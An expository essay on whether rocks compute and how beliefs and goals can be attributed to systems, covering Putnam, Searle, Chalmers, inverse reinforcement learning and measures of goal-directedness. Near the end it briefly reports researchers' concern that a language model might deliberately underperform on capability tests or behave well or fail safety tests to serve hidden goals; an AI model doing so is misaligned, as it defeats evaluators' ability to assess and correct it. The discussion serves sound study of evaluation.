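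The rock now goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. A traffic light that cycles through green, amber and red needs only a different grouping of the same seven states:

| Minute starting | State of the rock | Alternating automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | green |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | amber |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | red |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | green |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | amber |
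| 12:05 | s₆ | B | red |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | green |

The method works for any automaton that takes no input, given enough intervals. Putnam concluded that running the right program cannot be what gives something a mind, because then every rock would have a mind.

Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real state of the rock, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. A computer's memory cell also counts as storing a 1 in an enormous number of physically different conditions.

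### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion about the wall behind him. He claimed that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor, so the wall is running WordStar by the textbook definition of computation. He offered no proof, and he thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring causal relations among a program's states. His deeper claim was that nothing in physics makes a thing a 0 or a 1. Engineers may count 4 volts as 0 and 7 volts as 1, but they could just as well do the reverse.

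Searle compared computers with chairs. Explorers might find a chair-shaped object, but it would function as a chair only for someone who used it as one. He thought thermostats were different, because what makes something a thermostat is its physical effect. On this view, an observer can discover that a device keeps a room at 20°C, but can only assign a computation to it.

In his earlier Chinese room argument, Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. He meant to show that symbols have no meaning on their own. His 1990 argument adds that a machine does not even have symbols until somebody interprets it. Searle therefore allows machines only *as-if* intentionality, meaning that people find it convenient to describe them as if their states were about things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's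 *The Chinese Room Argument*, he accepts that it would be reasonable to attribute understanding to an android that behaved just like a person, but only until one learned that it was a computer.

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objects to Searle's claim that a state is really about something only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. Dennett imagines neurophysiologists who find one state in a spider that tracks where a fly is in the web, and another that tracks the best route to it. On Searle's view, these states can represent the fly and the route only if the spider is conscious, even though they would have the same effects either way. It is unclear how the neurophysiologists could find out whether the spider is conscious. This does not refute Searle, because a distinction can be real even if nobody can test for it, but the distinction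 doesn't help anyone predict where the spider will go.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers replies to Putnam that running a program depends on what a system *would* do as well as on what it did. To run the alternating automaton, a rock must go from A to B whenever it is in A, however it got there. Putnam's grouping covers only what happened during one seven-minute stretch. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither group. Many automata also have states that do not come up in a particular run, and no states of the rock correspond to them under Putnam's grouping.

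A slightly more complex object, with a clock and a dial, avoids both problems. The clock moves through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting provides another series of states, which an interpreter can match to the states that the automaton did not enter. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no inputs. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

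A clock can't be interpreted as running a program that responds to inputs, because its states don't depend on them. But an object that records all its inputs enters a different state after each different sequence of them, so an interpreter can again match its states to whatever the program requires. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives. If the machine also has a dial and records its inputs, it counts as running a program that works out whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

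Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have parts, which he calls *combinatorial state automata*. A state of the Game of Life, for example, is a list of values, one for each cell. A physical object runs such an automaton only if each value corresponds to a separate region of the object and changing one region would affect the others as the automaton's rule requires. If an engineer switches one cell in the glider program's stored grid, its neighbours respond according to Life's rule. A rock would almost certainly fail this test. An object could still pass trivially if every part recorded the previous states of all the parts, but with three parts, each record would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps.

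Chalmers thinks that even this impossibly large object should not count as running the program, and admits that his definition fails to exclude it. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) retreats to a weaker claim than Putnam's, that for a limited time every open system goes through the *trace* of a program, the sequence of states in one particular run. Chalmers would agree that Putnam's rock does this, but he and Bishop disagree about whether running a program requires more. Chalmers mentions a puzzle from Tim Maudlin that makes this hard to settle for consciousness. Blocking an idle part of a machine changes what the machine would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this could change what the machine experiences. The puzzle matters less for goals, because people attribute goals partly to predict what a system will do in new circumstances, and a trace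 contains no information about those.

One object can also run several programs at once. Suppose an electronic gate produces 7 volts if both its inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 7 volts means "false", it computes "or", because the output is false only when both inputs are false. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so both meet Chalmers's requirement. Oron Shagrir argues that such cases undermine the view that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Chalmers finds them harmless, because only a small fraction of objects run any given complex program, and which ones do is an objective matter.

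That answer works for programs but not for what they represent. The letter-counting loop compares bytes whether or not anyone has ever looked at it, but that doesn't settle whether it is counting a's or slashes.

Some philosophers still side with Searle. *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World* (Schweizer and Jablonski, 2013) defends the view that whether something runs a program depends only on what an observer ascribes to it. But according to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, nearly everyone who writes about the philosophy of computation agrees that it would be very bad if every object performed almost every computation, because calling something a computer would then be trivial.

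### Beliefs and goals as an imagined environment

McGregor and colleagues show that a similar difficulty arises for beliefs and goals even when an observer knows everything that Putnam's argument left out. They use a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett's intentional stance and assume that the observer knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it never receives.

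The framework represents a policy as a *transducer*. At each step, a transducer produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and becomes a new transducer. For example, a vending machine that receives a coin becomes a machine that will release a drink when someone presses the button. The framework does not model the mechanism inside.

To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer imagines an environment for the system. This *teleo-environment* is another transducer, which takes the system's outputs and returns its inputs. At each step it also produces a signal of either "success" or "nothing", which the system never receives. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give the formal definitions. With π for the system's policy and ε for the imagined environment, the attribution is permissible if, for every other policy π′,

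P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε)

The observer may say that the system believes it is in ε and is trying to succeed there if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding in ε. The real environment may be completely different. ε includes both how the world responds and what counts as success, so it represents a belief and a goal that can't easily be separated.

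A rock can be interpreted as having many different beliefs and goals. If all it can do is lie still, it has only one possible policy, so no other policy can do better in any environment. It is therefore permissible to say that the rock wants rain and believes it can't affect the weather, or that it wants to win at chess and believes lying still is a winning move.

Systems that can do more than one thing always have a permissible attribution of beliefs and goals too. An observer can say that the system believes nothing it does will affect its chances of achieving its goal. Every policy does equally well in an environment like that, so every policy is optimal.

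### A device that always outputs 0

Other attributions are more specific. An attribution *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one, so anyone who knows the attribution can work out what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues prove that an attribution can specify a policy exactly when the policy is deterministic, meaning it involves no randomness.

A policy that makes random choices is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. The average can equal the maximum only if every policy in the mixture achieves the maximum, so the random policy is never the only best one, which proves one half of the result. The other half requires only an environment in which success becomes impossible as soon as the system does anything other than what it actually does.

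Consider a device that can output 0 or 1 and always outputs 0. The table compares its policy with one that outputs 1 on the third step and 0 on all the others:

| Imagined environment | Chance of success, always 0 | Chance of success, 1 on the third step | Always outputting 0 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fragile*: each 0 has a 1/2 chance of bringing success, until a single 1 ends all hope | 1 | 0.75 | the only optimal policy |
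| *Slow*: like fragile, but the chance is 1/10 | 1 | 0.19 | the only optimal policy |
| *Forgiving*: each 0 has a 1/2 chance of bringing success, and a 1 does nothing | 1 | 1 | one of many optimal policies |
| *Fatalistic*: the chance of success is 0.3 whatever the device does | 0.3 | 0.3 | optimal, like every policy |
| *Contrary*: each 1 has a 1/2 chance of bringing success, and a 0 does nothing | 0 | 0.5 | not optimal |

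Saying that the device believes 0 brings success does not fully explain its behaviour in the forgiving environment. The device needs to succeed only once and has unlimited time, so it could output a few 1s and still be certain of success. Every output matters only if a single 1 does permanent damage.

The fragile and slow environments both specify the device's policy, and the fatalistic one permits it. So if we know that the device believes it is in the fragile environment, we can predict all its outputs, but we can't infer that belief from the outputs. The device might instead expect success to take much longer, or think that nothing it does matters. We can at least rule out that it believes it is in the contrary environment.

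The mathematics does not capture some differences between beliefs. "Each 0 may bring success until I output a 1" and "success may come at any step unless I have output a 1" describe the same fragile environment. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of that number is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. When they attribute beliefs to a system, they mean only that it behaves consistently with those beliefs, not that it thinks about them.

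McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem, including a device that outputs 0 because it is broken. They call this result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because it means we can't recognise agents as the systems whose behaviour is optimal for some goal.

The theorem compares a system with all possible policies, and the result changes if memory is limited. Suppose a driver has to pass one motorway exit and take the next, but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always takes the exit leaves too early, and one who never does misses both. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives a 1/4 chance of leaving at the right place, which is the best a driver without memory can do. In this restricted setting, an attribution can specify a random policy.

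### Updating on a failure that may not have happened

Beliefs should change as a system learns more. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, after each step the system's new policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. However, the update must also count "no success on this step" as evidence, even though the system has not observed this and it may be false.

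For example, a hospital robot might have two doses of a medicine, at least one of which must reach the ward, and receive no confirmation of delivery. A power supply drives either a delivery tube or a lift, with a 90% chance that it is driving the tube. The robot sends the first dose by tube. Sending the second by tube as well would succeed 90% of the time, but sending it by lift always succeeds, because the lift works whenever the tube has failed to deliver the first dose. The best policy therefore uses the lift, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning still gives the tube a 90% chance of working. The robot acts just as if it had become certain that the first dose did not arrive.

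McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*. An observer who would rather attribute ordinary Bayesian beliefs can instead attribute a goal that can be achieved only once. On this account, the robot still gives the tube a 90% chance of working, but a second delivery by tube would be worth nothing. Both accounts predict the same actions, so nobody can tell from the robot's behaviour whether its beliefs or its goal is unusual. The theorem guarantees only that the updated attribution is permissible, and there are usually many other permissible ones.

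### Looking at the internal states

A policy leaves out how a system produces its outputs, so this framework can't distinguish a program that searches for gliders from a table of stored answers that behaves in the same way. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also interpret a machine's internal states. POMDPs, or partially observable Markov decision processes, are problems in which an agent has to act without seeing the full state of its world. Biehl and Virgo accept an interpretation if it meets two conditions:

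1. It assigns probabilities to the hidden states of the world for each internal state of the machine, and when an input changes the internal state, these probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires.
2. The machine's output is always the best action given those probabilities and the attributed goal.

In the example, the internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. Under the interpretation, m is the probability that something hidden, say a switch, is in position 1 rather than position 2. The machine outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise.

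Suppose m is 0. The machine outputs 1, and if it then receives input 1, its own formula sets m to 15/20 − 1/2, which is 0.25. According to the attributed model, the switch has by now moved to position 1 with probability 1/2. Input 1 appears with probability 1/5 if the switch is in position 1 and 3/5 if it is in position 2. Bayes' rule therefore gives the same answer as the machine's formula:

(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25

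This interpretation would have been wrong if the formula had set m to 0.4. An attributed goal can also be wrong. The problem comes from a 1978 paper by Edward Sondik on minimising costs, and the machine's outputs make sense if the numbers in the goal are costs, but Biehl and Virgo label them as rewards. If they were rewards, a machine certain of position 1 would choose an output worth 0 over one worth 4, and no later gain would make up for the loss.

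Looking inside does not exclude every trivial interpretation, though. If a machine follows a fixed rule, an observer can invent a hidden state that always matches the machine's internal state. The observer can then say that the machine is certain of this hidden state and that its goal is to produce exactly the output it produces. This interpretation meets both conditions. The conditions also don't constrain what the machine does after an input that the attributed model counts as impossible, so an observer can keep a bad attribution by choosing a model that counts any conflicting inputs as impossible. Biehl and Virgo also require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so the machine may be reasoning perfectly about a world that doesn't exist.

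### Informative and trivial attributions

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not determine which permissible attributions are better, although Dennett's view centers on the intentional stance working better for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer depends on the limits on a system's resources. But some attributions are uninformative for simpler reasons.

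A device that always outputs 0 can be interpreted as believing that nothing it does matters, but this is uninformative because the same belief would fit any behaviour, including outputting 1 or playing chess. The device can also be interpreted as believing that it must do exactly what it does. This interpretation rules out every other policy, but an observer has to know the device's whole policy to state the belief in full.

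Suppose a thermostat's sensor reports "cold" or "warm" once a minute, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off each minute. Over ten minutes, its decisions can depend on up to nine earlier reports, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible situations for a decision. The attribution "it must do exactly this" needs an entry for each situation. The shorter attribution "it wants the room to be warm and believes that the heater warms it" covers every decision except the first, which is made before any report arrives. An observer who has seen the thermostat in twenty situations can use the shorter attribution to predict what it will do in the others, but the longer one would still have about a thousand blank entries.

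Putnam's mapping has the same fault. In a comment on LessWrong, Petroncini suggests that a genuine mapping is one we could state before running the computation and independently of it. The rock fails this test, because we have to work out a program's answer before we can say which state of the rock counts as that answer. A clock passes it for the alternating automaton, since we can say in advance that odd minutes count as A and even minutes as B. This result seems acceptable, because a clock could be used to switch something on and off every minute.

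An attribution is even more informative if it describes the real environment. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. An observer who attributes to the thermostat the belief that the device it controls warms the room can predict this and can also say that the belief is now false. Saying that a rock "wants to stay where it is" predicts only that it will not move by itself, and, as McCarthy held about stones, an observer can explain that without ascribing any beliefs.

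## Inferring what a mouse wants from what it does

McGregor and colleagues start from a system's complete policy and work out which beliefs and goals would fit it. An observer usually sees much less. The standard toy case in machine learning is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese. If the mouse walks to the cheese, most people will say it wanted the cheese. It is harder to explain why this account is better than its rivals, or to measure how much better.

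### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards, looking for a reward function that would explain a given policy or examples of behaviour.

Alignment researchers are interested in inferring reward functions from behavior because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles and crashing instead of finishing the course. If a program could infer what people want by watching them, nobody would have to write it down. A reward function also carries over to new places better than a list of moves. If someone moves a wall, a robot that copies the mouse's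 turns will walk into it, while a robot with the mouse's reward function can look for another way round.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor and walks right until it reaches cheese at the end. All of these reward functions make that walk optimal:

- 1 for reaching the cheese
- 10 for reaching the cheese
- 1 for reaching the right-hand end, with or without cheese
- 1 for every step to the right
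- 0 for everything, which makes every possible walk optimal

The difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of 10 doesn't matter, because the mouse prefers the same things either way. An experimenter can test whether the mouse wants the cheese or the right-hand end by moving the cheese. Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel developed the early algorithms between 2000 and 2004. These algorithms avoided the reward of 0 by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin.

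With enough experiments of this kind, an observer could in principle identify the goal. But Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that this requires an agent that sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. They doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions, and people certainly don't. Later algorithms therefore assume *noisy rationality*, meaning that an agent is more likely to take better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. This assumption works badly when the mistakes are systematic, because the algorithm will tend to treat a mistake that somebody makes every day as a preference.

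### Five accounts of one mouse

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

To see the problem, suppose the cheese is to the left or right of the mouse and a lamp is on or off. When the lamp is on, the mouse goes to the cheese. In the dark it always goes left, so it misses the cheese whenever the cheese is on the right. At least five accounts fit everything it does:

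| Account | Reward | Planner | What a helper who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 for cheese | Best move in the light, left in the dark | Leave the lamp on |
| Mirror image | −1 for cheese | Worst move in the light, left in the dark | Take the cheese away |
| Perfect maximiser of R | R: 1 for any move this mouse would make, 0 for others | Always the best move | Leave the mouse alone |
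| Perfect minimiser of −R | −1 for any move this mouse would make, 0 for others | Always the worst move | Stop the mouse from doing what it does |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | The same moves whatever the reward | Anything at all |

These accounts agree about every move in all four situations, so watching the mouse for longer won't help us choose between them. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. New environments don't remove the problem either, because one can redefine R to cover whatever the mouse does there too.

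Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't pick out the sensible one. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward that together fit the mouse gives the mouse's policy, so no fitting account can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into any of the last three accounts, for example by giving a reward of 1 to each move that matches it, so those three are about as simple as any fitting account can be. The mirror image is about as simple as the sensible account, since it only adds minus signs.

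This weakens an apparent advantage of describing a thermostat as wanting a warm room, which is that the description is short. The trivial attribution can be stated almost as briefly, as "It wants to do whatever a device that wanted a warm room would do."

The proof is limited because a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code, which seems fair. They also only conjecture that the sensible account of a human being is *more* complex than the trivial ones. Their reason is that it would have to include many details about people's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The sensible account of the mouse is short, so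 it may tie with its rivals. But if it does, we still can't use simplicity to choose between leaving the lamp on and taking the cheese away.

People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. One candidate is the assumption of rationality that the intentional stance requires. It rules out the mirror image, the minimiser, and the indifferent mouse. It doesn't rule out the perfect maximiser of R, which is more rational than the sensible mouse because it never makes a mistake. To exclude that account, an observer also has to restrict what can count as a goal, perhaps by requiring goals to be about where the cheese ends up rather than which moves the mouse makes.

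For a real mouse, we also have evidence from its ancestry. Mice that avoided food would have left few descendants, which is a good reason to prefer the sensible account to its mirror image. A program's training history might help in the same way.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) tries to make such attributions exact by stating their assumptions mathematically. It replaces the mouse with a triangle and the cheese with four coloured balloons, then compares two kinds of explanation for the triangle's path. One treats the triangle as a *device*, which chooses each move based on its last move and what is directly in front of it. The other treats it as an *agent*, which has one of the balloons as its goal and takes the shortest route there, apart from occasional mistakes.

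The observer begins by giving each kind of explanation a probability of 1/2, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

Here P(path | agent) is an average over all the agents under consideration, and P(path | device) is an average over all the devices. The probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report imply these odds:

| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
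|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route is better evidence of a goal than the direct one. It leads to a balloon that is hard to reach, so a mouse following a simple reactive rule would rarely get there, while the direct route is fairly easy to explain without a goal. Neither explanation fits the random path well, but the calculation has to divide all the probability between them.

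The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In one test, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, then turns and goes to the green one. If the observer considers only agents that keep the same goal, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to one. If the observer also considers agents that occasionally change goals, the odds for the same path favor the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe agency as relative to an observer's background knowledge and computing power.

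They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if it's too cold, start heating", is about as short as the goal, "keep the temperature near the setting". The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is a clearer case of wanting something. It reacts to the board without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot about its behavior.

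### Whether the mouse would adapt

A stone may be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour is then optimal for stopping the water, though nobody thinks the stone is trying to stop it. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that a method that considers only what a system actually does may count this stone as an agent. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The stone is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

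Their mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but there is ice, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. An experimenter can change the ice, the cheese or both:

| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Chance of cheese if it goes right |
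|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has had time to learn about each change will go right, left, left and right, whereas a mouse with a habit of going right will go right every time. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake by giving it cheese at random, regardless of where it stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese.

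This test still needs an assumption about the planner. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent chooses the best available policy under every change the experimenter makes. Without that assumption, someone could say that the mouse hates cheese and adapts perversely to each new condition.

An ordinary thermostat is goal-directed in Nagel's sense, but it fails this test because it doesn't change its behaviour when a cooler replaces its heater. Kenton and colleagues note that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. They say the same about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is fixed, and only the training process would have responded to a different world.

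That is a useful way to divide the credit for a thermostat's success between the device and its makers. But a program with fixed weights can still pass, because a fixed policy can include a rule for learning from what happens. The calculating hospital robot would have such a rule if it kept updating its estimate of the lift.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model includes the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the result will be that the mouse values its position. Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame.

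### Goal-directedness in bits

The test for adaptation gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree. Following Dennett, they ask how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. In slightly simplified notation, it is

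MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, s is what it observes, d is the choice it makes and n is the number of options it has. The sum covers all its choices, and E is the average over what happens when it follows π. Each q is a model of how a creature with the goal would behave. There is one model for each level of success at the goal, and each is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. The models therefore cover an incompetent mouse that wants cheese as well as a competent one.

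In the simplest case, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and makes a single choice. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The model that predicts it best also goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, whereas a random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, the score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53

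| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 0% | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure for 80% is 0.19, the same quantity in different units. A mouse that makes ten such choices and gets them all right scores 10 bits, because there is ten times as much evidence that its success was no accident.

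At the bottom of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's result with respect to cheese was an accident, and consistently avoiding cheese is also unlikely to be an accident. They suggest giving the score a minus sign if the mouse does worse than chance. That is reasonable, but it works only because we assume that creatures tend to get what they want, which the mirror-image account denies.

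The measure deals with the perfect maximiser of R by letting the observer exclude the mouse's moves from the possible goals. Otherwise, every deterministic system would get the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, much as every such system has an attribution that specifies its policy. MacDermott and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very informative.

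### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections involve strange cases, such as a grid with no cheese. Every strategy for finding cheese there is equally good, so nobody can tell a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about. They conclude that, unless qualified, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

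MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't much of a problem if the score measures evidence of a goal. A mouse in a grid without cheese can't show whether it wants cheese, so testing that requires adding some.

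In another case a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer draws the diagram of causes, which could show the mouse's choices as affecting the outcome or not. But the formula gives a score of 0 for both diagrams, because when every choice leads to an equally good outcome, the only model of a creature with that goal is one that chooses at random. The score can rise above 0 if the observer also records how quickly the mouse falls in, but then the observer is asking about a different goal.

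Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. Cream cheese might do just as well. An observer can always add another condition to the description that has made no difference so far. Theories of representation faced the same difficulty with the frog that snaps at pellets.

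MacDermott and colleagues' own results support this objection. They prove that if a choice affects a final outcome only through some intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. A mouse that can eat the cheese only by reaching its square will score at least as high for wanting to be on that square. They also tested policies in a small grid with a cliff, where a program earns reward for reaching a goal region. When the region was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for pursuing the reward. When the region covered two to four squares, the score fell to between about 17 and 21, because it was easier to succeed by accident. But when the method searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed above 30. The best policy always went to the nearest squares, so an observer would have concluded that the program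 wanted to reach only those, a narrower goal than the one the programmers had set.

Someone who uses these measures can reply that experiments narrow the options. Offering the mouse cheddar and cream cheese in the same grid, for example, will show whether it prefers one. No series of experiments will exclude every alternative, but an engineer needs to exclude only those that would lead to different behaviour in situations that matter. If two goals would always lead to the same behaviour, the engineer will make the same predictions whichever one they attribute to the mouse.

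Rajcic and Søgaard also object that real agents affect one another. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations soon become impractical. This limits MEG, which treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment. Kenton and colleagues can represent several agents, but their method merges agents that share a goal.

### Reading a task from the weights

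Looking for goals inside the system may not avoid these difficulties. In a simple test of this approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting randomly generated points into two classes. They then trained other classifiers, called probes, to identify a network's task from its weights. With enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights, because networks with very different weights can perform the same task. They allow that the design of the probes might explain the failure, but a more flexible probe did no better.

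This is weak evidence against goals inside networks. For a given design, a network's answers depend only on its weights and its input. If networks that learned different tasks gave different answers to some inputs, their weights must have contained the difference, and the probes failed to extract it. If they always gave the same answers, their behavior did not differ. A network that sorts points also has no goal in the sense of bringing about an outcome across varied circumstances. The experiment does show that raw weights can be a poor place to look, and researchers more often examine what a network computes as it runs.

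Rajcic and Søgaard add that even a mouse's internal state may not be enough to determine its goal. A mouse might search for something yellow without being aware that it is after cheese. As with the magnetic bacterium, one would have to look at the mouse's surroundings or history to say whether it is looking for cheese or for something yellow.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. That seems right, but it doesn't make the measure a matter of opinion. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on a frame will agree about the speed of a train. Two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goal and the environment will likewise calculate the same score for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state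 their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, looking for features such as persistence. But someone running a simulation also has to decide what to record and what counts as persisting.

### Unwilling or unable

A mouse that finds the cheese only 80% of the time may not care much about cheese, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Its MEG is 0.28 bits either way. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team first estimated a model's abilities in controlled conditions, then worked out the best it could do on a larger task with those abilities, and compared this with its actual performance.

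Suppose tests show that the mouse can identify the direction of the cheese 80% of the time. It can then reach the cheese at most 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If it does reach the cheese that often, it is making full use of its sense of smell. If it succeeds only 65% of the time, it achieves half of the possible improvement over chance, and something other than its sense of smell must explain the shortfall.

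Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt and colleagues found goal-directedness in language models to be distinct from performance and consistent across tasks. This is useful evidence because a model that can't do a task needs different treatment from one that can but doesn't.

The method relies on the model doing its best when researchers test its abilities. If the mouse is just as half-hearted in the smelling test, the researchers will underestimate its sense of smell and overestimate its interest in cheese. A language model might also have a reason to do badly. Arghal and colleagues, who studied a language model in a grid, note that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a safety test, to serve those goals. They recommend examining internal states as well as behaviour.

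### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows exactly what a system wants may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI has a model of the world and always chooses the action that model implies is best. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the AI's actions in the environment where the observer has watched it. They then ask what the observer can infer about the AI's behaviour in a new environment.

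In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its goal is to make good outcomes as frequent as possible. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is either normal or raised in this simplified version. The AI is then put to work on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at normal. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree completely about the original patients, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure:

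| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, model A | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A will keep choosing treatment 1, while an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0, even though both have the same goal and are perfectly rational. We couldn't have told them apart by their earlier behaviour.

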